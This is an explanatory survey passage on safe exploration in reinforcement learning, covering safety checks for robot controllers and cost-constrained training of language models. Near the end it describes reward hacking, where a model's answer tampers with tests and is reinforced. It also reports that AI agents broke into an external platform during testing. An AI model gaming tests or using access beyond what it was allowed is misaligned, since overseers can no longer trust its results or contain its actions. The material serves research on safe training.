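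Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts (2019), in *Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models*, train a Gaussian process to predict how each action changes the state. Given a policy, they chain these predictions together to get a probability distribution for the state at each step. If qₜ is the probability that the state at step t is safe, the estimated probability of a safe run is

Q(θ) = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T

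The learner uses gradients computed from the model to maximise R(θ) + ξQ(θ), where R is the predicted reward, Q is the predicted probability that the policy is safe, and ξ is the weight on safety. Before running the resulting policy, it checks whether Q exceeds a threshold, for example 90%. If not, it raises ξ and optimises again without running the policy. If the policy is safer than necessary, the learner runs it and lowers ξ for the next round.

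The test was a simulated junction that two cars were approaching, where the learner controlled the acceleration and braking of one of them. Its policy was a small network with 20 units. Polymenakos and colleagues repeated the training 48 times, with at most 15 trials each time, and compared it with a method that had a fixed penalty and no safety check:

| Method | Collisions | Trials | Collision rate | Average cost |
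|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check, adjustable weight | 30 | 526 | 5.7% | 8.89 |
| Fixed penalty, weight 1 | 614 | 720 | 85% | 5.06 |
| Fixed penalty, weight 10 | 32 | 720 | 4.4% | 9.87 |
| Fixed penalty, weight 20 | 81 | 720 | 11% | 9.96 |

Cost here measures how poorly the car did its task, so lower is better. With the safety check, the collision rate was below the permitted 10% but slightly higher than with the best fixed penalty. The main advantage of the check is therefore that nobody has to find that penalty by trial and error, which in this case could cause hundreds of collisions.

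Polymenakos and colleagues' method assumes that the dynamics are smooth and that the model's uncertainty is realistic. It doesn't assume a safe starting policy, and it collects its first data before it has a model to check policies with, so it protects the later trials but not the first.

### ActSafe: planning for the worst plausible model

ActSafe applies SafeOpt's idea of a growing safe set to policies that the learner evaluates through a model of the dynamics. From the data so far, it forms a set of plausible models, all within a multiple of the estimated uncertainty. A policy is safe if its expected cost is within the limit d under the worst of them:

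max J_C(θ, f) ≤ d, over all plausible models f

The arm described earlier needs 10 cm to stop at a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared, but 12.5 cm at a rate of 4. If the data are consistent with rates from 4 to 6, ActSafe rejects a policy that starts to brake 11 cm from a person, because the arm might need 12.5 cm. Once further runs have narrowed the range to between 4.8 and 5.2, the worst case is 10.4 cm and the policy becomes acceptable.

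ActSafe gets this data in a first phase, in which it ignores the reward and runs the safe policies with the most uncertain predictions. It then maximises reward within the safe set. Without the first phase, the safe set might never grow enough to include the best policy.

As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode and the final policy is close to the best one reachable. They assume at least one safe starting policy, smooth dynamics and costs, Gaussian noise, and a known bound on how complicated the dynamics are. The number of episodes the theorem requires grows at least with the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies that number by at least 64.

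They tested a version with Gaussian processes on swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart. It incurred no safety costs over ten episodes of exploration. A version that used only the average model incurred safety costs, as did an exploration method without safety constraints, but both reached a higher reward.

For robots that learn from camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks and measured uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. In simulated navigation tasks, this version violated the safety limits much less than the methods they compared it with, though it earned slightly less reward than one of them. But it needed a warm-up of 200,000 steps during which safety violations did not count, because an untrained network cannot predict danger. At twenty steps per second, a physical arm would move without protection for almost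 three hours during the warm-up.

### Starting from a conservative policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOOPER, a method that keeps the safe starting policy available as a fallback throughout training. This policy can come from a simulator or old records, and it can perform poorly as long as it is safe.

Before each action, the method adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the arm takes the action and then follows the prior policy. If the total is below d, the arm takes the action. Otherwise the prior policy takes over.

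For example, suppose the budget for contact force is 3 units and the arm has used 1. If a fast movement followed by the prior policy would add at most 1.5, the total would be at most 2.5 and the movement can go ahead. Later the arm has used 2 units, and the next proposed movement could bring the total to 3.2, so the prior policy takes over. It can still finish within the budget on average, because the previous check already included the force it would add.

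The learner trains its own policy inside the learned model. A simulated episode ends wherever the prior policy would take over in reality, and the learner receives a cautious estimate of the return the prior policy would have obtained from there. If that estimate is 4 and another route would return 7 without the prior policy taking over, training favors the other route. A bonus for visiting uncertain states replaces ActSafe's separate exploration phase.

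Wendl and colleagues prove that, under assumptions similar to ActSafe's, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode with high probability. They also prove that the average reward lost per episode, compared with the best safe policy, shrinks towards zero over training. ActSafe's theorem covers only the reward of the final policy, so the agent may earn almost nothing while it explores.

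In five simulated tasks, SOOPER started with a prior policy trained on one version of the dynamics and continued learning on another. It stayed within the cost limit in all five and performed about as well as or better than every competing method that also stayed within the limit. It also stayed within the limit when the prior policy was learned from two million recorded steps, and when the agent controlled a pole on a cart from camera images.

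The most convincing test was on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The prior policy came from a physics simulator. Over five repetitions, Wendl and colleagues roughly doubled that policy's reward and kept the cost within the limit throughout training. The limit applies to expected cost, and they leave limits on the probability of reaching an unsafe state to future work.

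### What happens when an assumption fails

SafeOpt, ActSafe and SOOPER all need a safe initial policy θ₀, meaning one with J_C(θ₀) ≤ d or the equivalent for another kind of limit. If θ₀ is unsafe, the first run may already do harm. A few accident-free test runs provide little evidence about rare accidents, so the evidence that θ₀ is safe usually has to come from a simulator, demonstrations or years of normal operation.

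SafeOpt can also be unable to expand from a safe starting point. If L = 4 and the arm in the earlier example begins at setting 6, where the distance is 12 cm, SafeOpt can't admit any other setting, even though setting 5 is safer.

Conditions, such as whether anyone is near the arm, can also change. Berkenkamp and colleagues include them in the model as extra inputs, but this requires assuming a known safe setting for every condition that occurs. If none is known, the learner has to stop until an expert provides one.

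**A known smoothness bound.** Suppose the designer of the arm sets L to 1 instead of 4. After the first run, the learner calculates a distance of at least 18 − 8 = 10 cm even at setting 10, so it classifies all ten settings as safe, including the unsafe settings 7 and 8. Estimating L from data does not solve the problem because, as Fiedler and colleagues point out, the runs needed for the estimate would also have to be safe.

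Many implementations drop the Lipschitz constant L and rely on the Gaussian process alone, as Berkenkamp and colleagues did on the quadrotor. This moves the smoothness assumption into the model, whose settings, like L, the designer has to choose before learning starts.

**Calibrated uncertainty.** The true safety measure has to lie between the bounds for every θ and throughout training. The theory guarantees this, with high probability, if

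β = B + a term that depends on the noise and the data

where B is at least as large as the function's norm, a measure of how rough it is relative to the Gaussian process. Because this formula often gives very wide intervals, most implementations use a fixed β instead. The quadrotor experiments used 2.

Fiedler and colleagues tested this shortcut on a randomly generated function with a norm of 10. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times with each way of choosing β, and counted the runs that tried at least one unsafe setting:

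| Choice of β | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Formula, with B = 2.5 | 1,338 |
| Formula, with B = 10 | 0 |

With the correct B, the intervals are more than five times as wide as with β = 2. The middle row is more worrying in practice, because the designer follows the theory and asks for a 1% failure rate but gets 13%. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive B from realistic knowledge about a machine. Choosing a very large B to be safe can make the intervals so wide that the learner never leaves its starting region.

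They therefore propose a version of SafeOpt that does not use the Gaussian process to decide what is safe. If a run gives a measurement y, and the noise is never larger than E, a setting θ′ joins the safe set when

y − E − L × |θ − θ′| ≥ h

In the arm example, a measured distance of 20 cm and a noise bound of 2 cm give the same first safe set as before. The Gaussian process now affects only which safe setting the learner tries next, so a badly chosen β slows learning but doesn't endanger anyone. If L and E are correct, safety is certain rather than highly probable. Engineers are also more likely to know how fast a distance can change than the norm of an unknown function.

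These strict assumptions are worthwhile mainly when even one failure is unacceptable. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2021) separates such problems from those with a budget for failures, for instance when an unsafe setting only crashes an expensive simulation. With a budget, the learner can explore more boldly and may find a better policy.

Neural-network models have the weakest guarantee of calibration. ActSafe and SOOPER both measure uncertainty by disagreement within an ensemble, but networks trained on the same data can make the same wrong prediction in states the machine has never visited. Engineers can recalibrate the uncertainty against recorded data, but most of that data comes from states where the machine has already operated safely.

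## What value functions do better, and the methods that combine both

ActSafe and SOOPER can learn from few trials partly because they keep all their data on how the machine moved. Value-based methods can also keep their data, while most policy-gradient methods discard it after each update. This is the best argument that value-based methods are safer, because every trial on a real machine risks an accident.

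### Safer trials or fewer trials

The number of accidents during training is the accident rate per episode multiplied by the number of episodes. Suppose that with a policy-search method, the robot arm touches someone in 1% of episodes and needs 100,000 episodes to learn its task. With a value-based method, it touches someone in 5% of episodes but needs only 5,000 because the method reuses its data. The first method causes 1,000 contacts and the second causes 250, despite its higher accident rate. Reusing data reduces the total number of accidents whenever it cuts the number of episodes by a larger factor than it raises the accident rate.

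Contacts after training also matter, because an expected-cost limit allows the finished policy to keep causing them. If the value-based arm starts work with a contact rate of 1%, it causes another 950 contacts in the 95,000 episodes that the other arm is still using to learn. Its total is then 1,200, compared with 1,000 for the other arm. To keep its total below the other arm's, its finished policy would need a contact rate below about 0.8%.

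Old records remain useful after the policy changes because they show how the machine responds to an action, which does not depend on the policy. A learner can use them to estimate Q_C(s,a), the expected future cost of taking action a in state s. It applies the Q-learning update with cost in place of reward and the current policy's next action in place of the best one. Each record needs to contain only the state, the action, the cost and the next state, so one recorded collision can improve the estimate in every later update. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), by contrast, collects a new batch of data, including any accidents, for each update.

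Few studies report both the total number of failures during training and the failure rate of the final policy. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), which reports both, compares CPO with a policy-search method that reuses old data to estimate future failures. Both methods eventually had almost no failures per episode, but the one that reused data got there much earlier, so it had fewer failures over the whole of training. Comparing only the final policies would have hidden most of this difference.

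This is evidence for reusing data to estimate cost, but not for choosing actions greedily, because both methods chose actions with a parameterised policy.

### Removing unsafe actions from the list

Value-based methods usually choose from a short list of actions, which makes it possible to ban individual actions outright. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) apply the same condition as for projection, allowing an action only if it is safe now and leaves a safe way to continue. The test may reject some safe actions but must never accept an unsafe one.

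**Action masking** removes unsafe actions from the agent's choices. DQN, the deep version of Q-learning, then uses only the remaining actions to explore, to pick the greedy action and to compute the maximum in its learning target. In the earlier example of an arm with ten speeds, where only the fastest was unsafe, ε-greedy exploration led to an unsafe step in at least 63% of episodes. Masking the fastest speed reduces that to zero.

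Policy search can use the same mask when its actions are discrete, so masking is an advantage of short action lists more than of value functions. The masked policy sets the probability of each rejected action to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum. If the policy gives slow, medium and fast movement probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, removing fast movement raises slow to 62.5% and medium to 37.5%. Without a mask, a softmax policy cannot give an action a probability of exactly zero.

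A **shield** sits between the agent and the machine and checks each action before the machine executes it. Krasowski and colleagues describe one of the earliest, which Alshiekh and colleagues built in 2018. For the arm, it would work like this:

1. The designer writes the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. One rule might be that the arm never moves fast while somebody is within a metre.
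2. Software converts the rule into an automaton, which keeps track of whether events so far have broken the rule or come close to breaking it.
3. A model checker uses the automaton and a model of the surroundings to work out which actions are safe in each situation.
4. During learning, the agent proposes several actions in order of preference. The shield executes the highest-ranked safe one, or a random safe action if none of the proposals is safe.
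5. The learner updates its estimates using the action that the arm executed. It can also record the rejected action with a penalty.

A Q-function suits the fourth step well because sorting its values ranks all the actions. If the best action is unsafe, the shield can use the second best.

The main difficulty is computation. The time to build the automaton grows exponentially with the number of discrete states, so this shield works only for small problems. For continuous states, Krasowski and colleagues discuss methods that calculate every state a machine could reach. One of the most general, Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs reachability, becomes infeasible beyond about four state variables. A seven-joint arm has fourteen state variables, not counting the positions of people. Other methods scale better but can represent fewer shapes of safe region.

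The designer also needs a model that covers everything that might happen around the machine. People's behavior is hard to bound, so designers often settle for a weaker guarantee that doesn't cover accidents the machine could not have prevented. Under this guarantee, a robot arm that has stopped counts as safe even if somebody walks into it.

### A value function for getting back

Value functions can also estimate whether the agent will be able to recover. Moldovan and Abbeel based their definition of safe exploration on this ability to recover. An environment is **ergodic** if the agent can get from any state to any other, so that no mistake is permanent. Most exploration methods with proven guarantees assume ergodicity, but the assumption fails for a helicopter, which can't fly again after a crash.

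Their criterion assumes that the agent may be recalled at any step, with probability 1 − γ. A policy is δ-safe if, after a recall, some return policy can bring the agent home with probability at least δ. This probability accounts for the agent's uncertainty about its environment.

The agent needs one return policy that works across these possibilities. Suppose the way home is either left or right and the agent cannot tell which. A way home certainly exists, but the agent may go the wrong way.

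Planning with an average of the possibilities also fails. Suppose a door is either always open or always locked, with equal probability. In the averaged model, each attempt to go through succeeds half the time, so a robot that keeps trying will almost certainly get out. In reality, the robot has a 50% chance of staying trapped, however many times it tries.

Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method for every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore impose a stricter condition that they can check efficiently. After each step, the agent updates its beliefs and plans again in two stages:

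1. It computes a value v(s), a lower bound on its chance of getting home from state s. This is an ordinary decision problem with a reward of 1 for reaching home and a penalty for moves whose outcome is uncertain.
2. It maximises a bonus for seeing new places, subject to the average of v(s) at the recall time, less similar penalties, being at least δ. This is a constrained Markov decision process, which linear programming can solve.

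If the agent believes that a move between two squares is possible with probability p, the penalty is 2p(1 − p). It is largest when p = 1/2 and zero when the agent is certain. In the experiments, a penalty half as large would have been enough.

The second stage usually produces a random policy, and the agent sometimes wandered when following it. Moldovan and Abbeel fixed this by choosing the action with the highest safety value among those the plan allowed. Their method combines a constraint on the whole policy with a greedy choice based on a value function.

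They simulated a rover exploring two square kilometres of Mars, using real height data. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees. The second column shows how much the rover's uncertainty about the terrain fell over 15,000 steps, measured as entropy:

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
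| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no safety requirement soon got stuck in a crater. The safe rover learned more than twice as much, even with a 98% requirement, so safety and exploration did not conflict in this case. A rover that used the averaged model with a 98% requirement did as badly as one with no requirement.

Moldovan and Abbeel also argue that safety is a property of policies, because the same action in the same state can belong to both a safe policy and an unsafe one. Suppose a shortcut has a 1% chance of trapping the robot each time. Taking it twice leaves a 98.01% chance of returning, which meets a 98% requirement, but taking it three times leaves only 97.03%. A mask that depends only on the current state can't allow exactly two uses, because it must either always allow the shortcut or never allow it. The designer could remove this limitation by adding a count of past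 uses to the state, much as the methods for average limits described earlier add a memory.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) offers similar guarantees with less computation. It extends SafeOpt's growing safe set from policy parameters to the states and actions of a deterministic environment. With either method, requiring only a way back is not enough for the factory, because an arm that has hit somebody can still return to its starting position. Moldovan and Abbeel's framework can also limit the chance of leaving a set of safe states, but somebody has to specify that set.

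### Where learned cost values fail

Masks, shields and return policies all need prior knowledge of the environment. Without it, the learner has to estimate Q_C from experience, and its estimates are uninformative at first. In the setting of Bharadhwaj and colleagues, where failure is the only safety signal, the agent has to fail a few times before its estimates become informative.

Choosing the action with the best estimate makes errors worse, because it favours actions whose risk the learner has underestimated. Suppose ten actions each have a 5% risk of failure, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The lowest of the ten estimates will average about 1.9%, less than half the true risk.

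With continuous commands, the search for the best action can also end in a region where the arm has never moved and the network's value estimates are unreliable. Most methods that combine the two families therefore use a parameterised policy to propose actions and a value function to evaluate them.

### Conservative safety critics

Bharadhwaj and colleagues give the policy a safety critic that deliberately overestimates risk. Here Q_C(s,a) is the estimated probability that the episode will end in failure. The critic learns by minimising

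½ × (Q_C − its learning target)² + α × (average Q_C of recorded actions − average Q_C of the policy's actions)

The first term is ordinary value learning. The second raises the estimated risk of actions that the current policy tends to choose and lowers it for actions in the records. These adjustments cancel where the policy's choices match the records. If the policy tends to choose an action that the records rarely contain, the estimated risk stays too high, by an amount that α controls.

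The method uses the critic in two places:

**Rejecting actions.** The policy proposes an action, and the agent draws another if Q_C is above a threshold

ε = (1 − γ) × (χ − failure rate in the last round of training)

where χ is the permitted failure rate. At γ = 0.99, with 3% permitted and 1% measured, the threshold is 0.0002. If the measured rate is above 3%, the threshold is negative and no action can pass, because a probability cannot be below zero. In practice, the agent draws 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk, even if that is above the threshold.

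This avoids a search over all possible commands, but it still favours underestimates. With the errors in the earlier example, the lowest of 100 estimates would be about 5 points too low, enough to make a 5% risk look like zero. A critic that overestimates risk partly offsets this error.

**Constraining the policy.** Each update has to stay inside a trust region and keep the predicted failure rate at or below χ, with a learned multiplier for the safety limit. The prediction has the same form as in CPO but uses the critic's cautious estimates. With high probability, the new policy's failure rate is then at most

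χ + sampling error − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C / (1 − γ)²

Here δ is the size of the trust region, ε_C is the largest average cost advantage, and Δ is how far the critic overestimates the cost advantage on average. The last term is the excess that CPO's bound permits, and the overestimate reduces it. But at γ = 0.99, with the settings used earlier for CPO, that excess was 140, so cancelling it would take a Δ of 1.4, and a probability can't exceed 1. As with CPO, the experiments provide better evidence than the bound.

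Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, including a seven-joint arm pushing a block without toppling it and a four-legged robot learning to walk. They compared it with an unconstrained method, a fixed penalty for failure, an ensemble of safety critics without the deliberate overestimate, and CPO. Their method had a failure rate up to 50% lower than earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better reward.

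The agent still failed quite often at the start, even with a permitted failure rate of zero. Its failure rate dropped below the specified threshold after about 500 episodes of 500 steps, which would take about three and a half hours on a physical arm running at twenty steps per second.

They also prove a bound on total failures, which most guarantees for policy updates do not cover. If the permitted failure rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of steps so far, total failures grow only with the square root of training time. Four times as much training then causes at most about twice as many failures. However, learning slows down as the limit tightens.

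### Intervening when a backup would be safer

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, use a value function to decide when a backup policy should take over. The backup might simply slow the arm to a stop. It has to be safe from the start of an episode, but it doesn't have to earn any reward. In this method, called SAILR, Q_C(s,a) estimates the chance of failure if the arm takes action a and then follows the backup. The backup intervenes if

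Q_C(s,a) − Q_C(s, backup's action) > η

so the test compares the proposed action with what the backup would do. Suppose η is 0.01. If stopping has a 2% risk and moving fast has a 5% risk, the backup takes over. If the arm is already in trouble and stopping has a 60% risk, a fast movement with a 50% risk can go ahead. A fixed limit of 10% would reject both actions in the second case, although one is clearly better.

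The threshold η has to be very small because the extra risk it allows can accumulate at every step. At γ = 0.99, a threshold of 0.001 can raise the discounted probability of failure by as much as 10 percentage points, even if the cost values are correct.

When the backup intervenes, the learner's record of the episode ends with a reward of −1. This turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one that any standard learner can solve. Wagener and colleagues used PPO and proved that a near-optimal policy for this modified task is almost as safe as the backup, even after the backup is removed. The policy may earn less than the best safe policy if the best one would sometimes have triggered the backup. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of at most 1 per step, a 1% chance of triggering it means a loss of at most 2, out of a maximum return of 100.

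The proof requires that at least one action passes the test in every state. Otherwise, the policy might collect reward on its way to a state where every action triggers the backup, and incur the penalty only at the end. The comparison with the backup guarantees that some action passes, because the lowest estimated risk of any action is never higher than that of the backup's own action.

They compared SAILR with CPO and with two versions of a primal-dual method, one of which had a conservative critic. One task was a version of CPO's circling point robot. In the other, a simulated two-legged "half-cheetah" had to run fast while keeping one part of its body within a range of heights. With the cheetah, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than the other methods, and its finished policies earned about as much reward as CPO's. With the point robot, SAILR did better on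 reward, final safety and violations during training.

SAILR also had more help than the other methods. It had a backup policy and, in most versions, a model of the robot or a hand-designed estimate of danger. The results therefore show how much such knowledge helps, but not that SAILR would outperform the other methods if they had it too.

### Reusing data for the policy as well

The policy updates in both of these methods need data from recent behaviour. Off-policy constrained actor-critic methods, such as the six in the *OmniSafe* library, go further and train the policy from old records too. They train the reward and cost critics on stored data, then adjust the policy to raise

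Q(s,a) − λ Q_C(s,a)

for the actions it would now take in the stored states.

This design causes two problems. The policy moves towards any action whose cost the critic underestimates, and it may continue until the arm tries that action and the critic learns the true cost. The stored data are also a poor measure of how safe the current policy is. If the store holds a million steps and the current policy produced 20,000 of them, 98% of the stored costs come from other policies. Updating the multiplier λ requires the current policy's cost, so the learner has to measure it in recent episodes or rely on the critic.

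SOOPER, described in the previous section, addresses the first problem with its pessimistic cost estimate and its fallback policy. After a takeover, it gives the learner an estimate of what the fallback policy would have earned, instead of the fixed penalty of −1 that SAILR uses. That estimate is more informative when the fallback policy can still do useful work, but SOOPER has to learn a model of the machine to provide it.

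### One safety check on five learners

These methods change the learner and the safety component together, so it is unclear from their results which of the two makes them safe. Krasowski and colleagues came closer to an answer by adding the same safety check to five learners. One was DQN, a value-based method, and the other four were policy-search methods: PPO with discrete actions, PPO with continuous actions, and two off-policy actor-critics, soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD3. The tasks were to balance a pendulum and stabilise a simulated quadrotor that could move only in a vertical plane. Each learner trained with ten random seeds.

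They tried three ways of keeping the executed action safe:

- **Masking** limits the choice to safe actions. For continuous commands, they rescaled the whole range to fit inside the safe one. If commands run from −1 to 1 and the safe range is −0.4 to 0.4, a command of 0.5 becomes 0.2.
- **Replacement** executes a random safe action whenever the proposed one is unsafe.
- **Projection** executes the nearest safe action.

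Without the safety check, the learners still violated the limits after converging, including TD3, which converged much faster than the other four. With the check, none of the learners violated the limits during training under any of the three methods.

The simulator drew its random disturbances from within the bounds that the safety check assumed, which made the test less demanding. The result of zero confirms that the check worked as designed, but not that a designer could find correct bounds for a real quadrotor.

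Of the three methods, replacement earned the most reward on the quadrotor, on average across the five learners, and had to intervene much less often than projection. Projection tended to leave the quadrotor at the edge of the safe region, where fewer actions were safe at the next step. Small numerical errors could also leave the projection problem with no solution. Masking worked well with discrete actions, but the rescaled version gave mixed results on the quadrotor.

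A small penalty for each unsafe proposal improved both replacement and projection. With this penalty, the protected learners earned more reward on average than the unprotected ones. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that learning can be faster with fewer actions to explore.

The type of learner affects which action it should record after an intervention. If the policy proposes 50 centimetres per second and the arm executes 20, an off-policy learner can record the 20, because off-policy learning doesn't require the learner's own policy to have chosen the action. PPO does require this. With action replacement, recording the executed action lowered performance, and the effect was prominent with PPO. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend recording the proposed action with a penalty where possible, and the executed action only in off-policy learning. It is unclear whether the penalty makes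 the gradient correction of Gros and colleagues unnecessary in practice.

### Is it the learner or the safety component?

While a verified safety check is active, the agent's safety comes from the check. Krasowski and colleagues found no violations with any of the five learners when they used the check, but found violations without it. A study that reports zero violations with such a check therefore can't show whether policy search or Q-learning is safer.

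Once the check is switched off, safety depends on what the learner has learned. In one version of SAILR, a simple rule predicted the height of the cheetah's body part one step ahead and intervened if it was about to leave a slightly narrowed range. This version had no violations during training, but its final policy was consistently unsafe without the rule. A version that planned several steps ahead produced policies that stayed safe on their own. Wagener and colleagues think the simple rule sometimes left no acceptable action, which would violate the condition in their proof. The learner would then have been unable to avoid the intervention and would have had little incentive to learn to.

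A learned safety critic makes it harder to tell how much of an agent's safety comes from the policy and how much from the critic, because the critic's accuracy depends on the data the policy collects and the policy's behaviour depends on the critic. Researchers could separate these contributions by training each learner with and without the critic's filter, then running every trained policy without it. They would also need to report how often the filter intervened, since a policy that needs constant correction has not learned to be safe.

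### Trade-offs

Table-based Q-learning can also find the best of all possible policies, while policy search may stop at a local optimum. But the proof of this requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, including the dangerous ones. If a mask removes those actions, Q-learning can find only the best policy among the actions that remain. The guarantee does not hold in general when a neural network replaces the table.

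The last column of the table covers methods in which a policy proposes actions and a cost value or shield checks them.

| | Policy search | Value-based methods | Combined methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data reuse | Usually little, since most methods need data from the current policy | High | High for cost values; high for the policy only in off-policy methods |
| Action space | Discrete or continuous | Best with a short list | Discrete or continuous, but a continuous safe set can be hard to compute |
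| Type of constraint | Limits on the average cost of a whole policy | Bans on actions in each state; average limits need a mixture of policies or a memory | An average limit for the policy and a check on each action |
| Behaviour change per update | Small if a trust region limits it | Can be sudden, because the greedy action can flip | Small for the policy if a trust region limits it, but sudden when a backup takes over |
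| Local optima | Common | None for a table with full exploration; no general guarantee for networks | Common, and the check can also block the best policy |
| Needed beforehand | A feasible first policy, for most guarantees during training | A model of which actions are safe, or tolerance for early failures | A backup policy or a model, or tolerance for early failures |

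## Policy search on language models during training

A language model is a parameterised policy even before reinforcement learning begins. The state is the text so far, the action is the next **token** (a word or part of a word), and the parameters θ are the network's weights. In each state, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. Developers first train the model to predict existing text, so reinforcement learning starts from a policy that already writes sensibly, much as the ball-hitting robot started from a demonstrated swing.

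### Why value-based methods are rare here

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, too many for any method to search for the one with the highest value. A policy-gradient method avoids this search because it needs only a few sampled answers and their scores.

Choosing one token at a time makes the greedy choice easy, since a computer can quickly find the largest of 100,000 values, but learning those values is hard. A Q-function has to predict how well the finished answer will score for each possible next token after every partial text, whereas pretraining supplies only token probabilities. Taking the maximum of 100,000 noisy estimates also favours tokens that the learner has overrated.

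Existing value-based methods therefore tend to keep the pretrained policy and adjust it. Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, learn values from stored text and use them to shift the model's token probabilities. *Q♯* (2025) similarly steers a pretrained model with a learned Q-function, and reports better results on mathematics than earlier methods, with less drift from the original model.

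### One update of GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used policy-gradient method for language models. Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as a variant of PPO. For a programming problem, one update could go like this:

1. The model writes four answers to the same problem.
2. A grader runs tests on each answer. One passes and scores 1, and the other three score 0.
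3. The learner subtracts the group's average score and divides by the standard deviation. The passing answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failing answer gets −0.58.
4. The learner raises the probability of every token in the passing answer and lowers the probability of every token in the others.
5. Clipping removes the incentive to change any token's probability by more than a set fraction, often 20%. If a token in the passing answer had a probability of 30%, the incentive to raise it ends at 36%.
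6. A penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from a **reference model**, usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning.

PPO works in much the same way, but it trains a critic to supply the baseline instead of using the group's average. GRPO saves memory by dropping the critic, which is often as large as the model itself. However, this leaves GRPO without a learned value function to predict the reward of a half-finished answer, and a safety critic would have to be added separately.

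Clipping limits policy changes less strictly than a trust region does. Updates to other tokens can still change a token's probability by more than 20%. Changes in token probabilities also multiply over a long answer. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 20% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 10⁷⁹ times as likely.

The grader's accuracy also limits the quality of the update. If the one passing answer tampered with the tests instead of solving the problem, it still gets the advantage of 1.73, and the update makes tampering more likely. Researchers call this **reward hacking**.

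### Drift is not harm

With a penalty of weight β on the KL divergence from the reference model, the learner maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

and the best policy has a simple form:

π(answer) ∝ π_ref(answer) × exp(reward / β)

Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer to some question 0.1% of the time, and the grader mistakenly scores that answer one point higher than a harmless one. At β = 1, the best policy gives the harmful answer 0.27% of the time. At β = 0.1, it does so 96% of the time, because the extra reward outweighs the smaller penalty for drifting from the reference model.

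The penalty also helps preserve harmful behaviour that was there from the start. If the reference model answers harmfully 5% of the time and the grader scores harmful and harmless answers equally, the best policy keeps answering harmfully 5% of the time and incurs no penalty. Staying close to the old behaviour is safe only if the old behaviour was safe, as with the roboticists' small variations on a demonstrated swing.

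Some developers no longer use the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO for training models to reason at length, leaves it out because such training moves the model far from its starting point anyway.

### A cost limit on text

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) added the cost limit J_C(θ) ≤ d to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Neither clipping nor the reference penalty sets such a limit. In ordinary RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Dai and colleagues asked annotators to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so they did not have to weigh one against the other.

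The helpfulness judgements trained a reward model R. The harmlessness judgements trained a cost model C, which also learned from labels that marked each answer as safe or harmful. A positive cost means harmful and a negative cost means safe. The problem is then the familiar one:

maximise average R subject to average C ≤ 0

PPO updates the policy, with a learned Lagrange multiplier on the cost.

Dai and colleagues applied this to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds, and in the later rounds they added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53% to 2.5%. Human ratings imply that the final model would beat the original about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. Fixed weights on cost did worse, since very low or very high weights improved one quality but worsened the other.

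The limit applies to the average cost, which causes the same problem as with the robot arm. Nine overcautious answers with a cost of −1 each can offset one dangerous answer with a cost of +9. Peng, Guo and colleagues call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in RLHF via Rectified Policy Optimization*, presented in 2025. Their method penalises the excess cost on each prompt separately, so a needless refusal on one prompt cannot offset a dangerous answer on another.

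In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) deal with sampling error. They train the language model under a pessimistic version of the cost limit, then test it on separate data and accept it only if an upper confidence bound on its cost is within the limit. The test relies on the learned cost model, so it can't detect harm that the cost model misses.

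*SafeVLA* (2025) trains a robot model that takes images and instructions and outputs movements, with a CMDP limit on unsafe behaviour. In simulated household tasks, the cumulative cost of safety violations was 84% lower than with the best earlier method, and the robot succeeded at slightly more tasks.

For a chatbot, these methods only need to produce a safe final policy. Harmful answers sampled during training go to a grader, and nobody acts on them. The multiplier can therefore overshoot for thousands of updates without hurting anyone.

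### When the text is a command

Once a language model can run code or browse the web, exploration can cause harm during training, as it can with a robot arm. The model's sampled tokens become commands, which take effect before the grader scores them.

Several incidents in 2026 made this a practical concern. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. On August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

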